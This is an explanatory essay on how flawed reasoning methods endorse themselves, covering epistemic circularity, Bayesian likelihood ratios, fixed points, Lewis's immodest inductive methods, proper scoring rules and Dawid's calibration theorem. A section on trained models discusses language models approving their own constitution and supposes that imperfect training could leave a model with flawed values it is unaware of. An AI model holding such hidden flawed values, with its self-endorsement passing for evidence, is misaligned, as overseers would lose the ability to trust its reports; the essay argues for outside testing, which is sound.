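# Self-Endorsement of Flawed Reasoning

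## What does it mean for a way of reasoning to approve of itself?

Self-endorsement occurs when someone uses a way of reasoning to judge that same way of reasoning, or its output, and reaches a favourable verdict. Philosophers know it from the problem of induction, which concerns inferences from what people have observed to what they have not. Psychologists find it in people who are convinced by their own weak arguments, and computer scientists find it in language models that grade or correct their own answers. Self-endorsement is harmless if the reasoning is sound, but if the reasoning is flawed, its user gets no warning, and more reasoning of the same kind leaves the flaw in place.

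A standard example is a crystal gazer whom the philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), took from a 1957 book on induction by S. F. Barker. When someone asks her whether crystal gazing is a reliable way to answer questions, she says that it certainly is. She says she looked into the matter empirically, by putting the question to her crystal ball and seeing the answer "Yes" there.

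The joke works because she behaves like a careful person. She questioned her method instead of assuming it worked, investigated, and reported the result. If crystal gazing worked, her investigation would have been a good one.

Crystal gazing is a faulty procedure because its answers, over all the questions she asks, have nothing to do with what happens, though some will come true by luck. Having a faulty procedure is different from having a false belief. If she predicts rain for Saturday and Saturday is dry, her belief was false, but we can learn little about her method from that one error, since the weather service also forecasts rain for some dry Saturdays.

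A procedure can be faulty without approving of itself. Someone who settles yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin can toss it to settle whether coin-tossing is reliable, and about half the time the answer will be no. Someone who believes whatever a certain newspaper prints will have a reason, by that same rule, to abandon the rule if the paper admits that its reporters invent stories. The crystal gazer's procedure is also faulty, but its answer about itself is favourable, so as long as she relies on it alone she finds no reason to leave it.

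Wesley Salmon's *The Problem of Induction* describes a crystal gazer whose critics object that his predictions have a poor record. He replies that they are using their method to judge his, so in fairness he may use his to judge theirs. He looks into the ball and sees that science is about to have a very bad run. Each method now supports itself, and crystal gazing also counts against science.

The same thing can happen in pure logic, even with a rule that is indisputably invalid. Affirming the consequent is the mistake of arguing from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". For example, someone might reason that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained, although a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Salmon starts with two true premises, that coal is black and that, if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black. Anyone who reasons by the rule can then conclude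 that the rule is valid. Salmon gives a parallel argument for modus ponens, the valid rule that goes from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", and it works just as well. So both a good rule and a bad one can pass this kind of test. Lewis went further and argued that no method could keep its user's trust if using it led to the conclusion that some rival was more accurate.

### The basic terms

A reasoning procedure is a systematic way of going from evidence to beliefs or answers, whether a person, a formal system or a machine follows it. For induction, Lewis makes this precise by defining a method as a function C that takes a hypothesis h and a body of evidence e and returns a number C(h | e) between 0 and 1. Trusting the method means believing h, given e, to exactly that degree.

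Such a number is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence of 1 means certainty that a statement is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is appropriate for the statement that a fair coin will land heads. Credences let us measure how large an error is. If the gazer has a credence of 0.95 that any given reading will come true, and half of them do, her confidence is too high by 0.45.

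Finding that figure of 50 in 100 requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers, learned in a way that does not depend on the reasoner under test. An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the procedure under test. Here, a friend could write down a hundred of the gazer's yes-or-no predictions before the events and later count how many came true. If the gazer consults her ball to learn how the predictions turned out, she may well count a hundred successes, but she has not made an outside check. Philosophers call it "epistemic circularity" when someone relies on a source of belief to establish that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the term in this sense to William Alston.

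An outside check doesn't have to be perfect. A friend who miscopies one result in twenty still produces a count that doesn't depend on the ball. But a check can lose its independence in ways that are easy to miss. If the friend is unsure whether a vague prediction came true and asks the gazer to decide, the count depends on the gazer's judgment in exactly the cases where that judgment matters most.

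Researchers recently put the question to language models almost as bluntly as Barker's inquirer did. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. In its April 2026 report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described giving four of its models the full text and asking each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. All 25 replies from Mythos Preview had "yes" in the opening sentence, and all 25 also noted the circularity of asking a model that the document had helped to shape. In a separate exchange about its training, the model stated the worry more directly: "If any spec-trained model would endorse any spec, my endorsement is worthless".

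The company's other figures are weak evidence about whether the first half of that conditional sentence is true. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in only 48% of replies and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%, so being a Claude model does not guarantee approval. A real test would need models trained on different documents, including bad ones, and would check whether each endorsed its own. The remark about circularity, however apt, cannot replace that test, because a model trained on a bad document could also say "yes" and add the same remark.

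### Fixed points and attraction

Anthropic uses the word "self-endorsement" in its constitution, and wants models to have it because values that a model has examined and endorsed should hold up better under pressure than values that were merely imposed. If that is right, self-endorsement helps when the values are good, but a mistaken belief that held up equally well would be a problem, and its durability needs explaining. Self-approval explains why the gazer keeps her belief while nothing disturbs it, but it does not yet explain why she returns to it after a failed prediction or a talk with a sceptical friend.

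The mathematics of repeated processes calls this a fixed point, a state that a process of revision leaves unchanged. If F stands for one round of revision, then x is a fixed point when F(x) = x. Burbulla (2012), in *Chapter 5 and 6 Lecture Notes*, slides for a University of Toronto course, uses the example of squaring a number, which has two fixed points, since 0 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. Repeated squaring moves numbers near 0 toward it but moves numbers near 1 away from it.

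| Starting number | After 1 squaring | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.0201 | 1.0406 | 1.0829 | 1.8905 | 163.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.9606 | 0.9227 | 0.5256 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A value that starts at exactly 1 stays there, while one that starts at 1.01 grows without limit and one that starts at 0.99 shrinks towards 0. Burbulla calls 1 a repelling fixed point and 0 an attracting one. The slope of the function at a fixed point usually determines which kind it is. If the slope is between −1 and 1, each round shrinks a small distance from the fixed point towards 0, and if the slope is steeper, the distance grows. For squaring, the slope at x is 2x, which is 0 at the attracting point and 2 at the repelling one. In the table, the value that starts at 0.99 therefore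 roughly doubles its distance from 1 in each of the first few rounds.

The numbers between 0 and 1 can also be read as credences in a true statement, held by an imaginary reasoner who revises by squaring. Nobody reasons this way, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. Certainty that the statement is true, a credence of 1, is a fixed point, but a useless one, because any lower credence falls towards the other fixed point, 0. Even a credence of 0.99 drops below 0.01 in nine rounds. A reasoner who took square roots instead would climb towards 1 from any credence above 0, going from 0.01 to 0.1 to 0.32 to 0.56 and so on. Neither rule takes any account of whether the statement is true, so if it were false, the reasoner who squares would be the one who approached the right answer.

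Having a fixed point also does not show that a process of revision is sensible. Burbulla proves that any continuous function from a closed interval into itself has at least one fixed point, a value that the function leaves unchanged. Suppose that a new credence depends continuously on the old one and on nothing else. Revision cannot lower a credence of 0 or raise a credence of 1, so every such rule, sensible or not, leaves at least one credence from 0 to 1 unchanged. The theorem does not guarantee that repeated revision moves other credences toward that fixed point, and some processes never settle. For example, repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1 takes 0 to −1 and back to 0, and numbers close to either value approach the same cycle.

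The gazer's "Yes" is a fixed point because she can ask again and see the same answer. Whether it is an attracting one, which she returns to after a doubt, depends on how she handles the doubt. Say that three predictions fail in a week and her credence in the ball drops from 0.95 to 0.7. If she asks the ball about her doubt and it reassures her, her old confidence returns. If she asks her friend to start a tally, her credence may fall further. A stable error is a mistaken belief or rule that the reasoner's own revision process leaves in place or returns to, and the errors it returns to do the most damage. Even then, the mathematics guarantees a return only from states close enough to the fixed point, so an error that survives any number of small doubts may still give way to a large one.

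### Four sources of stability

A reasoner gathers evidence, interprets it, gives an answer, judges the answer and sometimes changes its habits as a result. A flawed procedure can make its own correction less likely at several of these steps.

A way of reasoning may approve of itself when it is judged by its own standards. If a pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 marks her own homework, she will mark 54 as correct, because the mistake that produced the answer also produces the mark. Marking the homework again will give the same result. Barker's crystal gazer is the pure case, because her test uses no evidence from the world.

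In other cases the procedure does take in outside evidence, but it also determines how to interpret that evidence. A man who is convinced that his neighbour despises him hears mockery in a friendly greeting and contempt in silence. More evidence doesn't help him, because he will take all of it as support for what he already believes.

The procedure may instead determine which evidence the reasoner gathers. A diner who had one bad meal at a restaurant never goes back, and so never learns that it has a new cook. Unlike the man with the neighbour, whose mind a hundred more greetings would not change, the diner would judge a new meal fairly, so one free dinner there would correct the mistake.

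Finally, a reasoner may be retrained on its own verdicts. Suppose a self-taught guitarist keeps the recordings that sound right to him and practises by playing along with them. If he always bends a certain note too far, the practice strengthens that habit. Self-grading alone leaves an error as it was, but retraining changes the reasoner and can entrench the error, because the reasoner learns from work it has approved. Developers do something similar when they train a language model further on the answers it gave and scored highly.

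Actual errors often combine more than one of these. A crystal gazer who blames failures on a cloudy ball is interpreting the evidence. If she also prefers questions about the distant future, she keeps most of the evidence from ever arriving, and if she models her technique on the sessions that felt most vivid, she retrains herself as well. Her friend's tally would deal with the excuse about the cloudy ball if they agreed beforehand what would count as a failure, but it wouldn't help with predictions for the year 2090, which neither of them can check.

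### Lying, ignorance and stubbornness

Lying can look much like self-endorsement from outside. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared using reason to prove reason reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. Both an honest man and a liar will say yes, so the answer is no evidence of honesty. But the liar's "yes" is not self-endorsement, because he knows he is dishonest, and his private reasoning may be sound. The crystal gazer believes what she says, so catching her in a contradiction would not expose a hidden opinion.

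Simple ignorance is different again, because nothing in the person's reasoning prevents them from accepting a correction. A traveller who does not know that the last train leaves an hour earlier on Sundays can correct her false belief by reading the timetable.

Stubbornness is harder to classify, because it doesn't always involve self-endorsement. Someone who keeps defending a bad argument because he hates to lose will often admit as much the next morning. He was wrong by his own standards, even while pride kept him arguing. But if he thinks it over calmly and concludes that he was right to hold out, because a person of character does not change his mind under pressure, then he has endorsed a habit that he should have caught by reflecting.

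## Is a method's own approval any evidence that it works?

A driver named Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works, though she has no reason to think so. She can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. On the first day the gauge reads "full". She concludes from this that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right. The next day it reads a quarter full, and she counts another success in the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and decides that the gauge is reliable.

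Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, credits the case to Jonathan Vogel, who published it in 2000. Stewart Cohen and others have argued about it since. Most of them agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong, because each of her steps seems reasonable. If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", the reading is correct. If ten readings in a row were correct, the gauge is very probably a good one, since a broken needle that stopped at random on one of five marks would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries. The mistake can't be explained by small risks adding up, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of getting through ten days without an error.

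Barnett concludes that Roxanne was wrong to believe even the first reading that the tank was full, because nobody should believe a source without some prior reason to think it reliable. His opponents hold the attractive view that we may sometimes trust a source we know nothing about, as people do when they ask a stranger for directions. But if Roxanne may believe the first reading, it is hard to explain why she may not conclude on the tenth day that the gauge is reliable. James Van Cleve is one of the few philosophers willing to accept her reasoning, because he thinks the alternative may be an implausible scepticism.

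A numerical version of the case replaces the needle with a single light that should come on when the tank is more than half full. Roxanne thinks it equally likely that the light works perfectly and that it goes on and off at random, and she has no idea how much fuel there is. Under Barnett's rule, her credence in a reading should equal the source's expected reliability, which here is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the chance that the light is random and wrong. If she keeps that doubt, she learns nothing about the light from the reading, because a working light and a random one were equally likely to come on. If she makes the mistake of dropping it and treats every reading as certainly right, the odds that the light works double each day. Without anyone looking in the tank, her credence that the light works rises from 50% to 80% after two days and 99.9% after ten.

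### When a source vouches for itself

Roxanne's gauge gives readings only about fuel, whereas the crystal gazer asked her ball about the ball itself. Barnett studies cases like the crystal gazer's using an imaginary island, adapted from Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles, where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor, Carol, meets an islander who is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says yes.

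This answer is some evidence that Carol has met a knight, because a fool would have said no half the time. Out of 100 such islanders, all 50 knights and 25 of the 50 fools would say yes. Knights therefore give 50 of the 75 yes answers, and Carol's credence that she has met one should rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

Oddly, she should trust what he says about his neighbour more than what he says about himself. If he tells her that a second islander, who is also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, is a knight, her credence in that should be 3/4. He is just as accurate about himself as about other people, but a fool who misjudges his neighbours will call some fools knights and some knights fools, while he can misjudge himself only by calling himself a knight, so all his errors about himself are favourable answers.

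A "yes" is less useful to Carol if the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly and so also claim to be knights. If all three types are equally likely, a "yes" raises the probability that the man she has met is a knight from 33% to 40%, but it raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. She should still expect him to be right 50% of the time, so she has no more reason than before to believe the next thing he tells her.

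Barnett uses this result against Keith DeRose's defence of Descartes. Descartes tried to show by reasoning that reason is reliable, and critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. DeRose replies that Descartes could have found by reasoning that reason is unreliable, so the fact that he reached the opposite conclusion is some evidence for it. That is true if the alternative to reliable reason is reason that errs at random. But Descartes was worried that a demon had made his reason systematically wrong, and we would expect someone with such a faculty to conclude that it is reliable.

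### How much an approval is worth

The same arithmetic works for any method that someone uses to assess itself. Let R mean that the method is reliable, U that it is unreliable, and A that its verdict on itself is favourable. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(R | A) = P(A | R) × P(R) / [P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | U) × P(U)]

where P(R | A) is the probability that the method is reliable, given that it approves of itself. Take 200 methods, half of them reliable. If 95 of the reliable methods approve of themselves and so do 90 of the unreliable ones, then 95 of the 185 approvals come from reliable methods. An approval therefore lifts the probability from 50% to about 51%. If only 20 of the unreliable methods approve of themselves, the figure is 95 out of 115, or about 83%.

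The two cases differ only in how often the unreliable methods endorse themselves, and nobody can learn that by studying a reliable method. Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to compare this rate with the rate at which reliable methods endorse themselves.

| Reliable methods that approve of themselves | Unreliable methods that do | Chance of reliability after approval | After disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
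| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

*All rows start from a 50% chance that the method is reliable. The third row is Carol's island without the knaves.*

When nearly every method approves of itself, a method's approval is almost no evidence that it works, but its disapproval can still be strong evidence that it doesn't. In the first row, disapproval cuts the probability that the method works from 50% to 33%. This is a reason to treat Lewis's demand, that a method should not recommend a rival over itself, as a minimum requirement that a bad method may also meet.

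The starting probability matters as well. If only one method in ten is reliable, a method's approval of itself raises the probability that it is reliable to only about 35%, even if reliable methods approve of themselves 95% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. Asking again usually doesn't help, because an unreliable method that approves of itself once will normally do so every time, for the same reason. In that case, 25 approvals are no stronger evidence than one. If the answers were independent, 25 approvals would raise the probability from 50% to 79%, even with rates of 95% and 90%.

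Estimating these rates requires ground truth. To find out that 20% of unreliable methods approve of themselves, someone must first sort a collection of methods into reliable and unreliable ones. Anyone who has the right kind of ground truth can often test the new method directly, so its self-approval matters much less.

In the last row of the table, approval counts against a method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives an extreme example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Induction leads us to expect that what has happened often will keep happening. Yudkowsky imagines beings who think instead that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a rule that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Philosophers call such reasoners counterinductivists.

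A counterinductivist who bets every evening that the sun will not rise has lost thousands of bets, so he thinks he is about to start winning. By his own rule, this reasoning is perfectly good. People who defend induction by its past successes do much the same thing. They apply their rule to its own record and reach a favourable verdict.

But induction supports its own use after a run of successes, while counterinduction supports its own use after a run of failures. If the counterinductivist began to win his bets regularly, he would expect the winning to stop and would lose faith in his rule. So if we knew only that he was confident, we could infer that he had been losing. That gives us a reason to treat his confidence as evidence against his rule, but it won't persuade him, because it assumes that a rule with a bad record will keep doing badly, which he denies.

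It is also sometimes reasonable to expect a reversal. Yudkowsky describes an urn from which someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white. If every draw has the same unknown chance of being red, and all values of that chance were equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour and drawn balls are not put back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. Drawing fewer reds than whites makes red less likely on the next draw in the first case and more likely in the second. The right answer depends on the urn, and a method's approval of itself cannot settle which kind of urn it is.

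### Sources that nothing else can check

Roxanne could settle her question by putting a dipstick in the tank. She would then be relying on her eyes, and someone could ask how she knows they are reliable. Anyone who keeps asking this about each source will eventually reach one that can't be checked independently. Reasoning is such a source, since any proof that it can be trusted is itself a piece of reasoning, and it was the subject of Thomas Reid's comparison with the man who vouches for his own honesty.

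Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers whether we can check sight without relying on it. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and I want to confirm that it's there. I can look for myself or have someone look at photographs from a camera, but both use sight. Even if ecology were advanced enough to deduce the bird's presence, it would rest on earlier observations. Our success in predicting and controlling events doesn't independently show that the senses are reliable either, because we find out whether a prediction came true by looking. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

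Alston thinks the senses can be used to support their own reliability. He imagines a long list of beliefs that people formed by using their senses, each with a report of whether it was true. Because 97% of them were true, the list supports the conclusion that the senses are reliable. The argument would be useless as a proof if that conclusion were among its premises, but its premises are about particular things, such as trees and goldfinches. Anyone who uses the argument relies on the senses in practice, but Alston points out that they can do so without first proving the senses reliable.

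Alston supposes that a person has good reason to believe there is a tree in front of her whenever it looks to her as if there is one and nothing counts against it. She can then use such beliefs as premises in an ordinary inference that gives real support to the belief that her senses are reliable. Some philosophers insist that she must first have grounds for thinking such appearances reliable. Alston answers that the same demand would then apply to the appearances and those grounds taken together, and so on forever. If we have to stop somewhere, he thinks, we may as well accept the appearances without requiring further grounds.

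Alston acknowledges that the argument can't win over someone who truly doubts the senses, because that person will reject its premises. It can only help someone who already relies on the senses and wonders whether that is reasonable. He also acknowledges that nobody can show that they are entitled to all of their beliefs, including the ones they use along the way, because within a few steps the attempt relies on the claim it was meant to establish. He thinks this should make us humble, but that we still know as much as we did before.

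His argument is good but conditional. It shows that circularity by itself does not discredit a source that is otherwise sound. A crystal gazer could copy every step, starting from the assumption that people have good reason to believe what they see in the ball. In *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, Sosna (2021) raises the worry that, without some further restriction, crystal gazing could support its own reliability as well as any other source could.

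Roxanne's record still differs from the one Alston imagines, because her way of keeping score could never have turned up a failure. If 97% of the beliefs in Alston's record were true, 3% were false, so someone must have been able to detect the senses' mistakes, which is easy in practice. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a second look shows that the supposed goldfinch is a yellow leaf. The general agreement among our senses is some evidence that they are reliable, because senses that worked badly would probably disagree more, but it is no evidence against a demon who makes all of them wrong in the same way.

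Yudkowsky also accepts that the loop is unavoidable. People can examine their minds only with the minds they have, so he advises them to use their full intelligence. He sees a large difference between declaring an assumption off limits and continuing to examine it, even when the examination depends on that assumption. He considers the objection that most possible minds would still be wrong even if they reflected until all their beliefs fitted together. He replies that human minds are not a random sample, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that reasoned like the counterinductivist.

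The reply is circular too, because we know about natural selection only by using the minds it is meant to defend. But unlike the gazer's "Yes", it rests on an inquiry that could have counted against our minds, and in part did. Yudkowsky finds specific reasons to distrust the brain in the same evolutionary history, because the brain evolved for life on the savanna, not for mathematics.

### Telling harmless circles from harmful ones

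If some circular support is acceptable and some is not, we need a way to tell them apart. Sosna explains why this is hard. If we need very little to be entitled to the premises of a circular argument, such an argument can support trusting a crystal ball. If we need evidence that the source is reliable, the argument assumes its conclusion and can't support trusting any source, including sight.

Richard Fumerton, as Sosna reports, would ban epistemic circularity altogether. That rules out the crystal ball, but if perception and memory are basic sources, it also means that nobody can have good grounds for thinking them reliable. Michael Bergmann, who wrote a 2004 paper on "malignant" and "benign" circularity, tries to avoid that result by allowing some circularity. Barnett counts him as a qualified supporter of a few arguments like Roxanne's.

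Whether anyone doubts a method is a poor test of whether its own approval is evidence that it works. The test has some appeal, since asking a suspected liar whether he is honest settles nothing, while a circular argument may do no harm when nobody has questioned the source. It also explains why such arguments never persuade sceptics. But a crystal gazer who had never had any doubts would pass, and a careful scientist who worried about her instruments might not, so the test is most lenient towards the people who are least likely to correct their errors.

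Barnett prefers to separate a person's own faculties from outside sources. Gauges and strangers need some prior evidence in their favour, while perception, memory and reasoning may not. He only sketches this proposal, but it handles the fuel gauge and the crystal ball. It is less helpful with faulty reasoning, because someone who habitually affirms the consequent is using his own faculty of reasoning. If he uses that habit to defend itself, the proposal gives him no reason to stop.

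Other philosophers, including Michael Titelbaum, object to "no-lose investigations", which can only favour the source under investigation. Their objection explains what is wrong with Roxanne's scorekeeping, and people can apply it without first knowing which sources are good. But it isn't strict enough. Carol's question could have counted against the islander, since a fool might have said no, yet she still couldn't have used it to tell a knight from a knave. A source must be able to fail the investigation, and bad sources must fail more often than good ones. Checking that second condition requires the likelihood ratio, and therefore ground truth.

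Yudkowsky proposes asking how a belief could have come to match the facts. He imagines a sheet of paper that says everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The two sentences support each other, but helium had no influence on what someone wrote there, so it would be a miracle if the figure were right. Eyesight is different, because light from the goldfinch reaches the eye. This is probably the most useful of the proposals, because it directs attention to the connection between the source and the world rather than the form of the argument. Its weakness is that people judge the causal explanation by their existing beliefs, and a crystal gazer who believes in spirits will have an explanation for how the ball shows the future.

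In a companion essay, *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky warns against treating consistency as a sign of truth. Someone who draws a map of a city from imagination and makes four copies will have five maps that agree and are all wrong. He also admits that he has not worked out how to formally distinguish the loops he accepts from ordinary circular logic. Nobody else discussed here has offered a formal distinction that would sort every case correctly unless we already know which sources are reliable.

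### A trained model's approval

Anthropic has to decide how to interpret its models' approval of their own constitution. The company says the document has a crucial role in training, which is one source of circularity. Its acknowledgements reveal another, because several Claude models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases wrote the first version of the text. A model that endorses the constitution may therefore be endorsing something that earlier models in its family helped write.

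Anthropic hopes Claude will endorse its values, but does not make safety depend on this endorsement. The constitution warns that imperfect training may leave models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". It explains at length why Claude should not undermine human oversight at present, but Anthropic wants Claude to behave safely whether or not it accepts the explanation. The constitution bases trust in anyone's judgment on insight into their intentions and abilities, which comes from direct checks, a track record or both, and a model's statement that it agrees with its values is neither.

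A model's approval of a document it was trained on is probably weak evidence that the document is sound, because training presumably makes approval more likely whether the contents are good or bad. If the model approved of 95% of sound documents and 90% of unsound ones, a "yes" would raise a 50% credence that a document was sound to about 51%, while a "no" would lower it to about 33%.

So it makes sense that Anthropic asks to know if Claude disagrees with its constitution after genuine reflection, and says that its approach could change as a result. Disagreement is useful evidence only if it is more common when the constitution is flawed. If a model withheld its approval out of general caution, or because of how someone phrased the question, that would reveal little about the constitution.

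Anthropic's request that Claude behave safely whether or not it agrees is also partly circular. Anthropic relies on training to give Claude good values and to make it accept correction, so one fault in the training could damage both. The company says that if its other intentions for Claude fail, it wants whatever influence the document still has to favour safety. A model's assurance that this has worked would come from the same training, so Anthropic has to test what the model does.

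## Why does a coherent reasoner expect its own beliefs to be the most accurate?

Lewis required a method for forming beliefs to be immodest, meaning that it recommends itself. A person can use her method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including her own, and it recommends whichever method comes out best on that estimate. To explain the requirement, Lewis imagined that *Consumer Reports* reviewed consumer magazines and named a rival as the best. Readers who trusted *Consumer Reports* completely would then have to drop it for the rival, whose advice about toasters may well be different.

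Someone whose method recommends a rival method should switch to the rival. If the rival recommends a third method, she has to switch again, and she can stop only when she reaches an immodest method, meaning one that recommends itself. Lewis therefore held that immodesty is necessary for stable trust. It isn't sufficient, since the crystal gazer's method is immodest too. The requirement helps more in choosing a method when fewer methods meet it.

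### Carnap's methods

To count them, Lewis took a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They apply to a universe of N things, each of which belongs to one of k kinds, such as the red and white balls in an urn. Each method adds λ imaginary things to the sample, spread evenly over the kinds. If s things are in the sample and s_i of them are of kind i, the credence that the next thing is of kind i is

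(s_i + λ/k) / (s + λ)

Suppose someone draws four balls and three are red. With λ = 2, her credence that the next ball is red is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. With λ = 0 it is 75%, the proportion she has seen, and with λ = 100 it is 51%. A higher λ makes her more cautious about learning from experience.

Lewis measured accuracy as Carnap did, by squaring a method's errors in estimating how common each kind is and averaging the squares over possible samples. He proved that, given a complete description of a sample, exactly one value of λ makes the method immodest. That value is greater than 0 for a mixed sample and 0 for a sample that is empty or contains only one kind of thing.

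This is a bad result because λ = 0 is a reckless rule. Someone who follows it is certain, before drawing any balls, that all the balls in the urn are the same colour, so after drawing one red ball she is certain that the next will be red. She expects her rule to be the most accurate because, if the balls really were all the same colour, jumping to a conclusion from one ball would always work.

The cautious methods fail because each recommends a slightly less cautious one. When the sample is empty, Lewis's equations reduce to a simple formula for the recommended value, λ′:

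λ′ = (N − 1)λ / (N + λ)

With an urn of ten balls, someone who starts with λ = 2 and follows her own advice will switch to 1.5, then 1.17, then 0.95. After forty switches her λ is below 0.01, even though she hasn't looked at a single ball. The reckless rule is an attracting fixed point of this process.

Lewis thought this worse than ordinary scepticism, because it would sometimes give us good reason to reject every method, while sceptics say only that we have no good reason to adopt any particular one. He kept the demand for immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy. The philosopher Stephen Spielman then proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis reported Spielman's proof that this change makes all of Carnap's methods immodest on any evidence, whereas only one had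 been immodest under the old measure.

### Scoring rules that favour one's own credence

The same thing happens with single credences. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

A person whose credence is p can work out what penalty to expect for any credence x:

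p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on x, and (x − p)² is smallest when x equals p. So she expects her own credence to score better than any other number. A scoring rule is strictly proper if this is true for every p from 0 to 1.

Imagine that Ann has a credence of 0.7 that a painting is genuine, and Ben has a credence of 0.2.

| Who is estimating | Expected penalty for 0.7 | Expected penalty for 0.2 |
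|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Ben | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Each expects to beat the other by 0.25, the square of the gap between them. If they judged 100 paintings with these same credences, Ann's estimates would be right if 70 were genuine, and Ben's if 20 were. If 45 were genuine, both would average 0.31, and both would have misjudged their own accuracy. Both pass the test of self-approval, even though they can't both be well informed about these paintings.

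Other scoring rules give different results. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, Ann would expect a penalty of 0.42 for her own credence and only 0.30 for complete certainty. She would then have a reason to become certain without learning anything new about the painting.

Many philosophers would reject the plain-distance rule for that reason. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, notes that theorists often require any measure of accuracy to be strictly proper. She agrees that rational people should rate their own credences as the best available, and thinks a good account of accuracy must yield this result. Allan Gibbard, whose view she discusses, thinks that strictly proper scoring rules measure how well credences guide action, not accuracy alone. Strict propriety is a sensible requirement, since Ann shouldn't become more confident just by scoring accuracy differently. But if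 we choose scoring rules so that everyone endorses her own credences, that endorsement can't also count in favour of those credences.

Scoring rules can reveal one kind of fault without any outside information. Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. If Ann gave 0.6 to the painting's being genuine and 0.6 to its being a fake, her penalties would total 0.52 whichever was true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would lower the total to 0.50 either way, so she could see that she should change. Someone who is already coherent has no alternative that is guaranteed to score better, so this criticism applies to neither Ann's 0.7 nor Ben's 0.2.

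### A forecaster who is certain of his own calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which he says 30%, on 60% of the days for which he says 60%, and so on. A Bayesian is someone whose credences are coherent and who revises them by taking what he learns as given. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a Bayesian forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast is certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

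The theorem applies to any set of days a critic picks out, such as Mondays or days after rain, as well as to the overall record. The critic only has to decide whether to include a day by the time the forecaster makes his forecast for it. If the set grows without limit, he gives probability 1 to the claim that the gap between his average forecast for those days and the actual proportion of rainy days will shrink to zero. This is because each forecast already takes account of everything he knows, including his past mistakes. By his own probabilities, the expected error of each forecast is therefore zero, so he is sure that his errors will average out.

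Dawid describes a forecaster who each day names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Even if 80% of past days were hotter than the figure he named, he must still think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding his latest figure. If he adjusted that figure because of his record, he would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concludes that anyone who wants to recalibrate such forecasts is incoherent.

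A coherent forecaster can still learn a lot. Suppose he assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, and initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, his forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is Carnap's rule with λ = 2. If he moves to a desert, he will soon predict dry days.

But suppose it rains every second day for 1,000 days. His forecast is then 501/1002, or 50%, and will stay close to that for as long as the pattern lasts. His overall record looks excellent, since it rains on half of all days. But if someone looks only at the days after rain, as Dawid suggests, his forecasts average about 50% and it has never rained. The forecaster remains certain that this gap will eventually close. He is coherent, but he ruled out from the start that one day's weather could affect the next,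 and he doesn't correct that error after 1,000 days of alternating weather.

Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and he thought people should assign a probability of zero only to things they can safely ignore. He suggested that forecasters treat their own beliefs the way doctors treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, using it while it works and replacing it when it clearly doesn't. This would be incoherent, and Dawid admitted that it might not improve the forecasts.

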